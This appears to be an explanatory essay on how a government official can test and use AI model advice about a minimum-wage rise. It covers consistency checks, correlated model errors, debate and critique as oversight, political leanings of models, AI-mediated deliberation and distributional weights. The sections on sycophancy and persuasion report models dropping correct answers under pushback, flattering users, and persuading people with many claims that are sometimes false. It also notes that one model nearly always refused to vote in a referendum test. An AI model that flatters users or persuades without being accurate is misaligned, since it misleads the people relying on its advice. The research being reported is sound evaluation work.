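The overall chance is an average of 30% and 20%, so it must lie between them, and 35% does not. Changing the 40% can't fix this, so at least one of the three unemployment forecasts must be wrong. Anyone who could bet at the model's odds would make money whatever happened. They would sell, for 35p, a ticket that pays £1 if unemployment exceeds 6%. They would also buy two conditional versions of that ticket, one for 30p that is valid only if the wage goes up and one for 20p that is valid only if it doesn't. The price of the invalid ticket is refunded. If unemployment exceeds 6%, the £1 they collect on the valid ticket covers the £1 they owe on the ticket they sold, so they keep 5p if the wage goes up and 15p if it doesn't. Economists call such a guaranteed win a Dutch book, and researchers use its size to measure inconsistency.

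The check doesn't reveal which answer is wrong. The official could make the forecasts consistent by changing any one of the three.

| Forecast that changes | Chance of unemployment above 6% with the rise | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, from 35% to 24% | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| With the rise, from 30% to 57.5% | 57.5% | 20% | +37.5 points |
| Without the rise, from 20% to 38.3% | 30% | 38.3% | −8.3 points |

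Depending on how the forecasts are corrected, high unemployment is either much more likely or somewhat less likely with the rise. The official shouldn't use the 10-point difference until it is clear which forecast was wrong. A good way to find out is to read the reasoning behind each answer and look for a factor that appears in only one.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed tests like this for models whose answers people can't judge one by one. One of the models tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. When a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. But rotation changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. A search designed to provoke failures found up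 to nine times as many as random sampling. An official who tries three or four checks could therefore easily miss a serious error.

### Consistent forecasts that are wrong

A model can pass this check and still give very inaccurate forecasts. If it answers 50% to every question about unemployment, its forecasts are consistent with each other. They are also consistent if it gives a 90% chance of high unemployment with the rise, 80% without it and 84% overall, even if those numbers are far too high for a healthy economy.

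In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy improves when contradictions are removed from the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1. Shifting the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency they measured, but improved the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, by only 2.8%. Prompting a language model to revise the forecasts also removed every inconsistency, but made the score 4% worse. A small model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts improved the score most, by 9.3%, although it left some inconsistencies. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

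Still, models that contradict themselves less tend to forecast better. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) ranked 15 models by the consistency and accuracy of their stock return forecasts, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten kinds of check on older models. The correlation between a combined measure and accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and how violations were scored. For the check in the wage example, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. Part of the pattern arises because better models do most things better, so making a given model more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate.

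A large gap between a model's direct answer and the implied one is a warning that the direct answer may be wrong. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short sets of records, such as a fault-inspection log, and asked for probabilities that he could calculate exactly. He then ran the same check as in the wage example. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. For every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors.

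The wage example's 11-point gap falls in the group that Potash treats as incoherent. In that group, the errors in the models' direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the two figures nearly matched. This is partly inevitable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, and the best two models had only two and four such cases. Still, if a model's two figures usually differ by less than 2 points and now differ by 11, the model has probably made a mistake.

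The official should choose checks that a model could plausibly fail. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 paper on forecasting, reports that most models did very well on simple checks, such as giving bitcoin no higher a chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000. The equivalent for the minimum wage is that a loss of more than 30,000 jobs can't be more likely than a loss of more than 10,000. A current model will probably get that right, so the official learns more from questions that link the wage decision to unemployment.

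### Changes that shouldn't move the advice

The official can also change parts of the prompt that have no effect on how many jobs the wage rise would eliminate, and see whether the advice changes. They can reorder the options, putting "leave the wage alone" before "raise it by 10%", or replace "10,000 of a million workers will lose their jobs" with "990,000 of a million workers will keep their jobs". They can also attribute the proposal to a party of the left and then to one of the right, or describe themselves as a supporter and then as an opponent.

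A model can give different answers even to the same prompt, so the official has to run each version of the prompt several times. Suppose the model recommends the rise in 16 of 20 runs when the official claims to support it and in 9 of 20 when the official claims to oppose it. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but it could easily produce a gap between 16 and 14.

The size of the change matters too. If rewording the prompt moves a job-loss forecast from 10,000 to 20,000, the decision isn't affected, because both figures are well below the break-even of 74,000. The official should also test changes that ought to matter, such as adding to the prompt that a new study found a loss of 100,000 jobs. The forecast should then rise, and the recommendation may well reverse. If the advice stays the same whatever the evidence, it is as useless as advice that changes with the wording.

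Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt for one of their models, GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant details made its forecasts up to ten times as inconsistent. The model also contradicted itself more when the prompt named the company or included a news headline about it, although this information seems useful. An official who pastes a minister's speech into the prompt for background may therefore get worse forecasts.

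Asking the same question in different words helps to distinguish gaps that vary with the wording from gaps that persist in one direction. Potash found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps stayed on the same side of zero for a given question, and asking again didn't help.

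### Models that agree with the user

The user's own opinion is the irrelevant detail that worries researchers most. They use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with the user, and they measure it in several ways. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back, and how often it repeats the user's opinions on subjects such as politics. A third measure is whether the model flatters the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a premise it should challenge.

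The official can copy the pushback test by replying "I think it would be far more than that" to the forecast of 10,000 lost jobs. If the model raises its forecast to 40,000, it has changed its answer without any new evidence. However, the model should reconsider its forecast if the reply mentions new payroll data.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave users more considerations in favour of their view than against it. Newer models were no better, but sycophancy did not increase significantly after 2024. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on personal advice in which AI systems approved of what users had done more often than people did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical. A colleague may therefore be a better source of objections than a chatbot.

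*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports experiments in which chatbots didn't polarise participants' choices, even when the researchers had made the chatbots more sycophantic. But if an official shows a minister five arguments for the rise and two against, all from a model that knew the official's opinion, the minister still gets a poor picture of the evidence.

The official can reduce sycophancy by wording prompts carefully. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and first-person wording increased sycophancy further. "What would a 10% rise in the minimum wage do to employment?" is therefore a better prompt than "I think we should raise the minimum wage by 10%". Better still, the official can ask for the best case for each option without revealing a preference.

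A model that always agrees with the user may pass the consistency checks, provided the user's opinion stays the same. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be more consistent made them more sycophantic, probably because agreeing with the user is a consistent strategy. The official therefore needs to test for both consistency and sycophancy. A model can pass both tests and still be wrong, because some errors are stable, like those Chen and colleagues found on field experiments.

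### When several models agree

If five models from different developers all recommend the rise, how much this should reassure the official depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five will be right 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no more often than a single model.

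The evidence suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

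Consulting models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so the models an official would most want to consult may be the least independent. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same six of 46 difficult science questions and were confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, but neither checking the models' confidence nor comparing answers across developers would have revealed these shared errors.

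For numerical forecasts, the official can calculate how much averaging helps. If n models each have a typical error s, and the correlation between any two models' errors is r, then

typical error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n).

Astra's record on trials corresponded to a typical error of 36,000 jobs. Averaging five equally good models would cut this to about 16,000 if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average would still have a typical error of about 30,000, and averaging a hundred models would only reduce it to about 28,000. The 0.6 is an assumption, because nobody has measured this correlation for minimum-wage forecasts.

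Averaging still removes some random error, even within one system. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of the same forecaster, its Brier score improved by 6.6%. To reduce the shared errors, the official needs a source whose errors have different causes, such as a labour economist or a calculation from payroll data. Combining human and model forecasts improved accuracy in the survey experiments that Bickley discussed.

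Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because two conflicting forecasts can't both be right. If four models forecast a loss of about 10,000 jobs and a fifth forecasts a loss of 80,000, the official shouldn't dismiss the fifth forecast just because it is in the minority. It may account for something the others omit, and it is the only one that would reverse the advice.

### Critique and debate

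Another model can also look for the flaw. In critique, the simplest method, one model gives the advice, a second criticizes it, and the official reads both. Debate is a more elaborate method, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which of them wins.

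The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose one model argues that the wage rise will eliminate 10,000 jobs, and its opponent argues for 30,000 because each 1% increase in prices reduces sales by 1.5%. The first model replies that the 1.5% comes from a study of a single town, where customers could shop elsewhere, and that the national figure is 0.5%. The official can settle much of the argument by reading that one study. The first model only had to find one weak step, which is easier than having to keep defending a number that doesn't fit the case.

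An error is much harder to find when the opponent's forecast comes from, say, a simulation with 200 equations. The first model may assign a high probability to the result being wrong but be unable to identify the faulty equation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an obfuscated argument and explains that the honest side may only be able to guess where the flaw is. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the choice between two immigration policies as an example of a question on which a compelling lie might beat the right answer.

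### What experiments with judges have found

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that in the first experiments on reading-comprehension questions, one or two rounds of debate between people didn't significantly help judges. In the paper's own experiment, debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, and debate worked better than hearing a single adviser. Debate therefore seems like a good way to bring out evidence the judge hasn't read. An official without time to read forty studies of the minimum wage is in a similar position to those judges, except that none of those studies measures the effect of next year's rise.

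In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Some judges held mainstream views on the subject and others were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources, and judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In others, judges heard from a single GPT-4o adviser whose assigned side was right only half the time, and accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When this adviser contradicted judges who had started with the correct answer, only 49.3% of them still had it at the end.

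A single adviser who is wrong half the time is an easy opponent for debate to beat. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges ended up right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% of the time after a wrong one. If the adviser had been right 70% of the time, the judges' accuracy would have been

0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% ≈ 70%,

the same as after a debate. With a better adviser than that, people would have done better to skip the debate, assuming they would have found the arguments equally convincing. Debate is therefore most useful as insurance when nobody knows how often the adviser is right, which is the official's situation on policy.

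*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which human judges chose between two statements about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, but a single adviser produced no improvement. Guessing would have scored 50%. The judges started below that partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. If the debate had only confused every judge into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, an increase more than half as large as the one observed.

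Groups of human judges whose votes were weighted by confidence improved the most, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. A ministry that has a cheap model judge the debate to save staff time can't assume the debate will make the model's judgments more accurate.

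In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when AI judges do benefit from a critic. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no clear difference in the other two.

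The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. When the critic didn't help, the judge tended to treat its objection as one more opinion. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one good critique may be enough. For the minimum wage, the official could start by asking a second model for the most serious error in the advice and then check whether the error is real.

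Nearly all these experiments use questions with known answers. Without those answers, researchers could see that a debate changed the judges' minds but not whether it brought them closer to the truth. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic for this reason, and they say nobody has tested whether their explanation holds in fields where a program can't check the answer.

Debate could be less effective on policy than on these test questions. The opponent can't quote a source that gives the number of jobs the rise will eliminate, because no such source exists. Both sides may also overlook the same thing. Carro and Rahman each used two copies of one model, and if neither copy mentions that employers might replace staff with machines, the official won't hear about it from the debate. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, but those models also share errors.

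### Advisers who persuade without being right

The main objection to critique and debate is that a persuasive adviser could win the judge's approval without being right, and there is now good evidence that AI is very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had almost 7,000 people chat online with an AI or a human persuader, many of them about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI still changed participants' self-rated agreement with a policy by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than these debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

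The reason seems to be the quantity of claims. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

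These results are a strong reason not to treat an official's approval of a memo as evidence that it is correct. They are weaker evidence against debate, because each participant heard only one side. In a debate, the opponent is just as fast and fluent, and hearing both sides improved accuracy in Rahman and Carro's experiments. However, if people can't recognise false claims, the side that makes more of them could still win a debate. Carro and colleagues also found that when groups of similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one.

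The official can limit how much each side writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI keep its messages about as short as the debaters' and send them about as slowly, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. If each claim takes ten minutes to check, checking a conversation takes two hours instead of about six, which a ministry can manage for a decision affecting a million workers.

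Waiting is another possible defence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a minister who has to decide this month can't wait that long, and people presumably forget good arguments along with bad ones. The experiment's AI also had instructions to persuade, which an adviser normally wouldn't have, although a model trained on people's approval may have learned to persuade anyway.

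A better defence is for the official to list the claims in the transcript on which the recommendation depends, and have someone check each one against its source before anyone decides. This doesn't require a wise judge to decide who won the debate. In the minimum-wage example, it might reduce a long argument to two disputed figures: the drop in sales when prices rise and the share of employers with the power to hold wages down. The ministry can get better data on both. If the two models use the same figures and still give opposite recommendations, another round of debate won't help, because the remaining dispute is about how many pay rises are worth one lost job.

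## When people disagree about what a good outcome is

Ministers can accept every figure in the minimum-wage advice and still disagree about the rise. Suppose they all knew that exactly 10,000 people would lose their jobs and 990,000 would earn an average of £1,200 more a year. One minister adds up the gains and losses and supports the rise. Another thinks a government shouldn't put some people out of work to increase other people's pay, even if the gains outweigh the losses. A third might object to stopping a café owner and a waiter from agreeing on £10 an hour, whatever the effects. A fourth might support the rise even at a net loss, because anyone who works full time should earn enough to live on.

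The first minister cares about welfare, meaning how well off people are overall. The second and fourth care about fairness, though they disagree about what it requires, and the third cares about liberty. Better data can't settle how much of one value is worth giving up for another. But an adviser can work out how far apart two people's values have to be before they would choose different policies.

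### The weight at which the advice changes

The earlier calculation treated £1 lost by someone who loses a job as equal to £1 gained by someone who keeps one. Let w be the number of times more that the lost pound counts, and J the number of jobs lost. The gains outweigh the losses if

1,200 × (1,000,000 − J) > w × 15,000 × J,

so the break-even weight is 0.08 × (1,000,000 − J) ÷ J.

| Jobs lost | Workers who gain for each one who loses a job | Break-even weight |
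|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 7.9 |
| 20,000 | 49 | 3.9 |
| 30,000 | 32 | 2.6 |
| 74,000 | 13 | 1.0 |

If 10,000 jobs are lost, as forecast, the calculation favours the rise unless a pound lost by those who lose their jobs counts more than about 7.9 times as much as a pound gained by the others. At 30,000 lost jobs, the top of the model's interval, that threshold falls to about 2.6. A minister who gives the losses double weight can therefore support the rise anywhere in the interval. One who gives them five times the weight can support it at 10,000 lost jobs but not at 20,000, so needs a better forecast. One who gives them ten times the weight should reject the rise unless fewer than about 7,900 jobs would be lost.

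Advice should report these thresholds instead of a single yes, so that a minister can see which values the yes depends on. British officials already have to do something similar. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising policies, tells them to calculate "switching values" at least for the option they prefer. A switching value is the point at which a change in one figure means an option stops being good value for money.

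Thresholds help only people who are willing to trade one thing for another. The minister who objects to banning a voluntary agreement has no value of w to compare with 7.9. For that minister, the advice should state the objection separately and include an option that avoids it, such as a tax credit for low earners. The credit leaves employers and workers free to agree on any wage, but taxpayers have to fund it.

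### Weights in official guidance

The thresholds above, like the earlier break-even in jobs, leave out the employers and customers who pay for the rise. Economists often give their costs less weight than the workers' gains, because an extra pound makes less difference to a richer household. HM Treasury turns this idea into distributional weights, which multiply each group's gains and losses according to its income:

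weight = (median national income ÷ median income of the group)^1.3.

The incomes are household incomes, adjusted for household size. Suppose the national median is £35,000, the affected workers' households have £25,000, and the employers and customers have £50,000. Suppose also that losing a job cuts a household's income from £25,000 to £10,000. The weight on its losses rises from 1.55 for the first pound lost to 5.10 for the last, and averages 2.72.

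| Group | Average weight | Unweighted change (£m a year) | Weighted change (£m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who keep their jobs | 1.55 | +1,188 | +1,840 |
| Workers who lose their jobs | 2.72 | −150 | −408 |
| Employers and customers | 0.63 | −1,188 | −747 |
| Total | | −150 | about +680 |

The rise is a net loss in the unweighted total but a net gain in the weighted total, which is a good reason for the Treasury's rule that officials must show both.

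By these weights, which reflect income alone, a pound lost by someone who loses a job counts about 1.8 times as much as a pound gained by someone who keeps one (2.72 ÷ 1.55). That is below the break-even of 7.9, and even below the 2.6 for 30,000 lost jobs. But unemployment can also damage people's health and self-respect, which a formula based on income leaves out, so a minister could reasonably choose a higher figure.

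The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers how to compare present and future benefits, used 1.0 for essentially the same quantity and cited estimates of up to 1.5. The choice hardly matters in this example because the weighted total stays positive for any exponent above about 0.2. The total is about £510 million with an exponent of 1.0 and £790 million with 1.5. The ministers could therefore skip the choice between 1.0 and 1.3 and discuss whether to weight incomes at all.

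Who ultimately bears the cost matters much more. Suppose employers pass two-thirds of it on to customers, as in the earlier calculation of price effects, and those customers also live in £25,000 households. Their costs then get the same weight as the workers' gains, and the total changes from a gain of about £680 million to a loss of about £44 million. The apparent dispute about values would then depend on who eats in cheap cafés, which researchers can check with a household spending survey.

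Batley (2026), in *Distribution Incidence Research*, found the same problem in a study for Britain's transport department. A faster train line benefits its passengers first, but landlords near the stations may then capture some of the benefit by raising rents. An unweighted appraisal tacitly treats a unit of benefit as worth the same whoever ends up with it. Batley finds the case for weighting benefits by who receives them persuasive, but reports that governments rarely do this in official policy work and that transport appraisals never do. One reason is that few transport models separate travellers by income.

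### The political leanings of models

If an official asks a model only for a verdict, the model's political leanings can affect the answer. Researchers usually measure these leanings by giving the model a questionnaire and comparing its answers with those of voters or politicians. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used Smartvote, which matches Swiss voters with candidates who share their views. One of its questions is whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

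All 66 models in the study were to the left of the average member of the Swiss parliament. They generally agreed most with left and centre-left parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Their positions were very similar, with no detectable difference between Chinese and Western models. Consulting several models therefore wouldn't give the official a range of political views.

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and asked them to vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always refused in the main test. The other eight were all less left-wing in their votes than in their questionnaire answers, and most matched the centrist party Die Mitte more closely than any other party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side's parties it voted with.

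This last result is weak, because a study of only eight models could easily miss a moderate link. The models may also have memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the public majority on 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memorisation can't explain the move to the centre, but centrist parties are usually on the winning side in Switzerland, so a model that had memorised the results would look centrist. Models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, though there were few of these.

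Two models seemed to favour the status quo. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three referendums and Mistral Large on eight, and both rejected left-wing and right-wing proposals about equally often. An official could mistake this tendency for a considered judgement that the minimum wage should stay where it is. To check, the official can describe the 10% rise as existing law and ask whether to repeal it. If the model advises against both the rise and its repeal, and identifies no drawback to switching, it is probably favouring whatever is already in place.

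Other researchers have found that questionnaires predict some of what models write. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with free text from seven models. The two sets of political scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases. Questionnaire results can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on three questionnaires, but their answers shifted a lot when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

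Neither a questionnaire nor a forced yes-or-no vote is much like a policy memo, so the dispute remains open. The dispute matters less if the model reports a threshold, because the minister then decides how to weigh the outcomes. The model's leanings could still affect its forecast, for example if it relies more on studies that found few job losses. The official can check for this by comparing the forecast with a meta-analysis.

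### Asking the public

Governments can also put the value judgement to the public. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected but representative group hears from experts, discusses a question and makes recommendations. France, Canada and Iceland have all used large assemblies for national policy decisions. In the United States, public consultations helped to replace the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which critics thought unfair to older patients and some other groups. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula, which weighed ten factors. But the process took 20 years (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*).

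Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built an AI system to speed up such discussions. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, without seeing each other's.
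2. A language model writes many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The participants rank the leading statements and criticise the winner.
4. The system writes new versions that respond to the criticisms, and the participants rank those too.

In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. In one of the main experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not move closer together.

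The system's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. That weight rose to 36% after the criticisms.

The researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for raising the minimum wage, one of the nine questions discussed, rose from 77% to 85%. The statistical evidence for that change was marginal, and the assembly had no stage for hearing experts or establishing facts. If nobody had mentioned the danger, its members might have agreed even more strongly on a rise that would eliminate 100,000 jobs. Support of 85% is evidence of what participants wanted after the discussion, not of how many jobs the rise would eliminate.

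People can also agree on a statement and still disagree on a policy. Nearly everyone could endorse "Low-paid workers deserve more, and we should protect jobs", including people who would vote in opposite ways on the 10% rise. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is useful for planning the next discussion, but a minister still has to decide whether to approve the rise.

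An assembly could help more by answering the question the advice depends on. The official could ask each member whether they would accept one person losing a job so that 99 others gain £1,200 a year, and then ask again with 32 instead of 99. If most members say yes both times, a majority accepts the trade across the model's whole interval. If most accept it at 99 but not at 32, the government has a good reason to spend money on a better forecast.

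Someone also has to choose how to combine the answers. Suppose five people rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and all five rate another 6. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues say that an earlier version of the system explored choosing by the total and choosing by the lowest rating. The 2026 paper *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites two critics of the system. Palomo Hernández argues that choices like this one, and the choice of training data, build a view of what deliberation is for into the system. Volpe questions whether a system should aim for consensus at all, since Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

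The people harmed by the policy may also be missing from the assembly. In a country with 50 million adults, a random assembly of 200 would include about four of the million affected workers, and almost certainly none of the 10,000 who will lose their jobs. The organisers could invite more low-paid workers, but nobody knows in advance which of them will lose their jobs.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest a way to include far more people. A thousand residents could split into 100 groups of ten, and the system would look for agreement between the groups' statements in two further rounds. They warn that the results might be bland, and that people could misstate their opinions to influence the outcome. Members of an employers' federation, for example, would have a reason to do so if a real minimum wage depended on the result. They leave open whether people would take part in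 good faith when the stakes are real. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying still take participants' time. But each representative has to guess how the person it represents would answer a question such as the one about 99 raises and one lost job.

### Who should decide

Some critics think the whole approach rests on a mistaken premise. In *Public policymaking*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, MacQuillan argues that AI replaces policymaking with a distorted kind of technical action. He says the results look objective because they come from data, but they leave existing institutions and inequalities in place. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and says that listening to the people affected would have prevented both. He wants people's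 councils and popular assemblies instead.

His examples involve software used on individual families, not advice about whether to adopt a law. He also claims that AI only finds correlations and makes results less reliable, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's forecasts of new trials. But his political argument doesn't depend on AI being inaccurate. "The model recommends a 10% rise" hides a choice about whose losses count for how much, even if the forecast of job losses is perfect. The question can also hide a value judgement. An official who asks how to raise low pay at the least cost to employers has already decided that employers' costs should be kept down.

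Another essay for the foundation, Weal's *AI in public policy*, is more moderate. Weal blames similar scandals on the belief that AI can bypass messy political questions, but he thinks AI can help identify problems and compare solutions. His example is Charles Booth, who mapped poverty in London street by street in the late nineteenth century. Booth labelled the poorest class "vicious, semi-criminal", and a government could have used his work to justify harsh policing. A reforming government instead drew on it for old-age pensions and free school meals. Weal concludes that the politics behind a tool matter as much as the tool, and that governments can't leave their moral choices to a dataset.

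Defenders of explicit weights also worry about hidden choices, but they conclude that the weights should be published. Every decision on the minimum wage implies some view of how the gains compare with the losses, even if unwritten. If a minister approves the rise while expecting 30,000 lost jobs, and has no other reason for it, the minister is in effect giving those workers' losses a weight of less than 2.6. Publishing that number lets unions, employers and voters attack it. Critics have also accused the Green Book of technocracy. The British magazine Prospect says it is commonly misperceived as a rigid set of rules that relies too much on arbitrary valuations.

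Publishing a weight makes it easier to challenge only if people can understand it. Few voters could object to an exponent of 1.3, but most could say whether they would trade one job for 32 raises. The exponent can also look more scientific than it is. Economists can estimate how quickly the value of income falls as people get richer, but no estimate can show that a government ought to maximise total welfare. An official who uses weights should report them in plain terms, along with the objections that the weights can't capture.

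A third group holds that better advice doesn't determine who has the right to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others doesn't by itself give anyone authority over them. On this view, a government that simply adopted a model's recommendation would be acting wrongly, even if the recommendation was excellent, because the people subject to the law never authorised the model to make it. Parliament, by contrast, could set a worse minimum wage than the model recommended and still have the right to enforce it.

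Other philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, judge political procedures by their results and would give this right to whichever procedure works best. That is reasonable when choosing between two methods of forecasting unemployment, because people can agree on which forecast was closer. It is much harder to apply to the minimum wage, because the ministers at the start of this section would disagree about which result was best. They would first need a procedure for deciding that, and they could accept the procedure as fair without expecting to win.

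Estlund's argument allows plenty of uses of AI. A minister can take the forecast and the thresholds from a model, choose a weight, and defend it in parliament. If voters think a lost job should count for more, they can remove the minister at the next election. They can't vote out a model, and they can't hold a minister to account for a value judgement in the model's advice that the minister never noticed.

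## Introducing a policy so that its effects can be measured

A minister who has decided to raise the minimum wage still has to choose how to introduce the rise. If every employer must pay the new minimum from the same day, the government loses its best comparison group. If some districts start a year before others, the government can measure the effect on jobs by comparing them, and can test the model's forecast against the result.

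In *Reforms as Experiments*, Donald Campbell (1969) urged governments to plan such comparisons before they act. He complained that most social programmes ended without an evaluation anyone could interpret, and he blamed politics as well as poor methods. Politicians promote a reform as though it were certain to work, so they can't risk finding out that it didn't. Campbell proposed that they commit to solving the problem instead of to a particular solution. A government would announce that it was trying Policy A and would switch to Policy B if nothing had improved significantly after five years. The minister could name a tax credit for low earners as Policy B, which would make it less embarrassing to admit that the wage rise had failed.

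One of Campbell's examples is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff claimed to have saved 40 lives. But he had acted because deaths reached a record in 1955, and they usually fall the year after a record, whatever a governor does. Deaths fell in neighbouring states too. After comparing the states over several more years, Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some effect, but that at least part of the first year's drop was luck. A government that raises the minimum wage after an unusually bad year for jobs could similarly credit the policy with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

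### Ways to create a comparison

Campbell described several ways to introduce a reform so that researchers can measure its effect. The table adds the sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless parliament renews it.

| Design | When it is possible | Example for the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The policy can run in a few places without the rest. | Pair up similar districts and draw lots for which one of each pair gets the rise. |
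| Random order of introduction | Everyone will get the policy, but some can wait. | Draw lots for which districts start in April and which start a year later. |
| Eligibility threshold | A measured score decides who gets the policy. | Exempt firms with fewer than ten staff and compare firms just above and below the line. |
| Sunset clause with a fixed review | The law has to apply everywhere at once. | End the rise after three years unless parliament renews it. |

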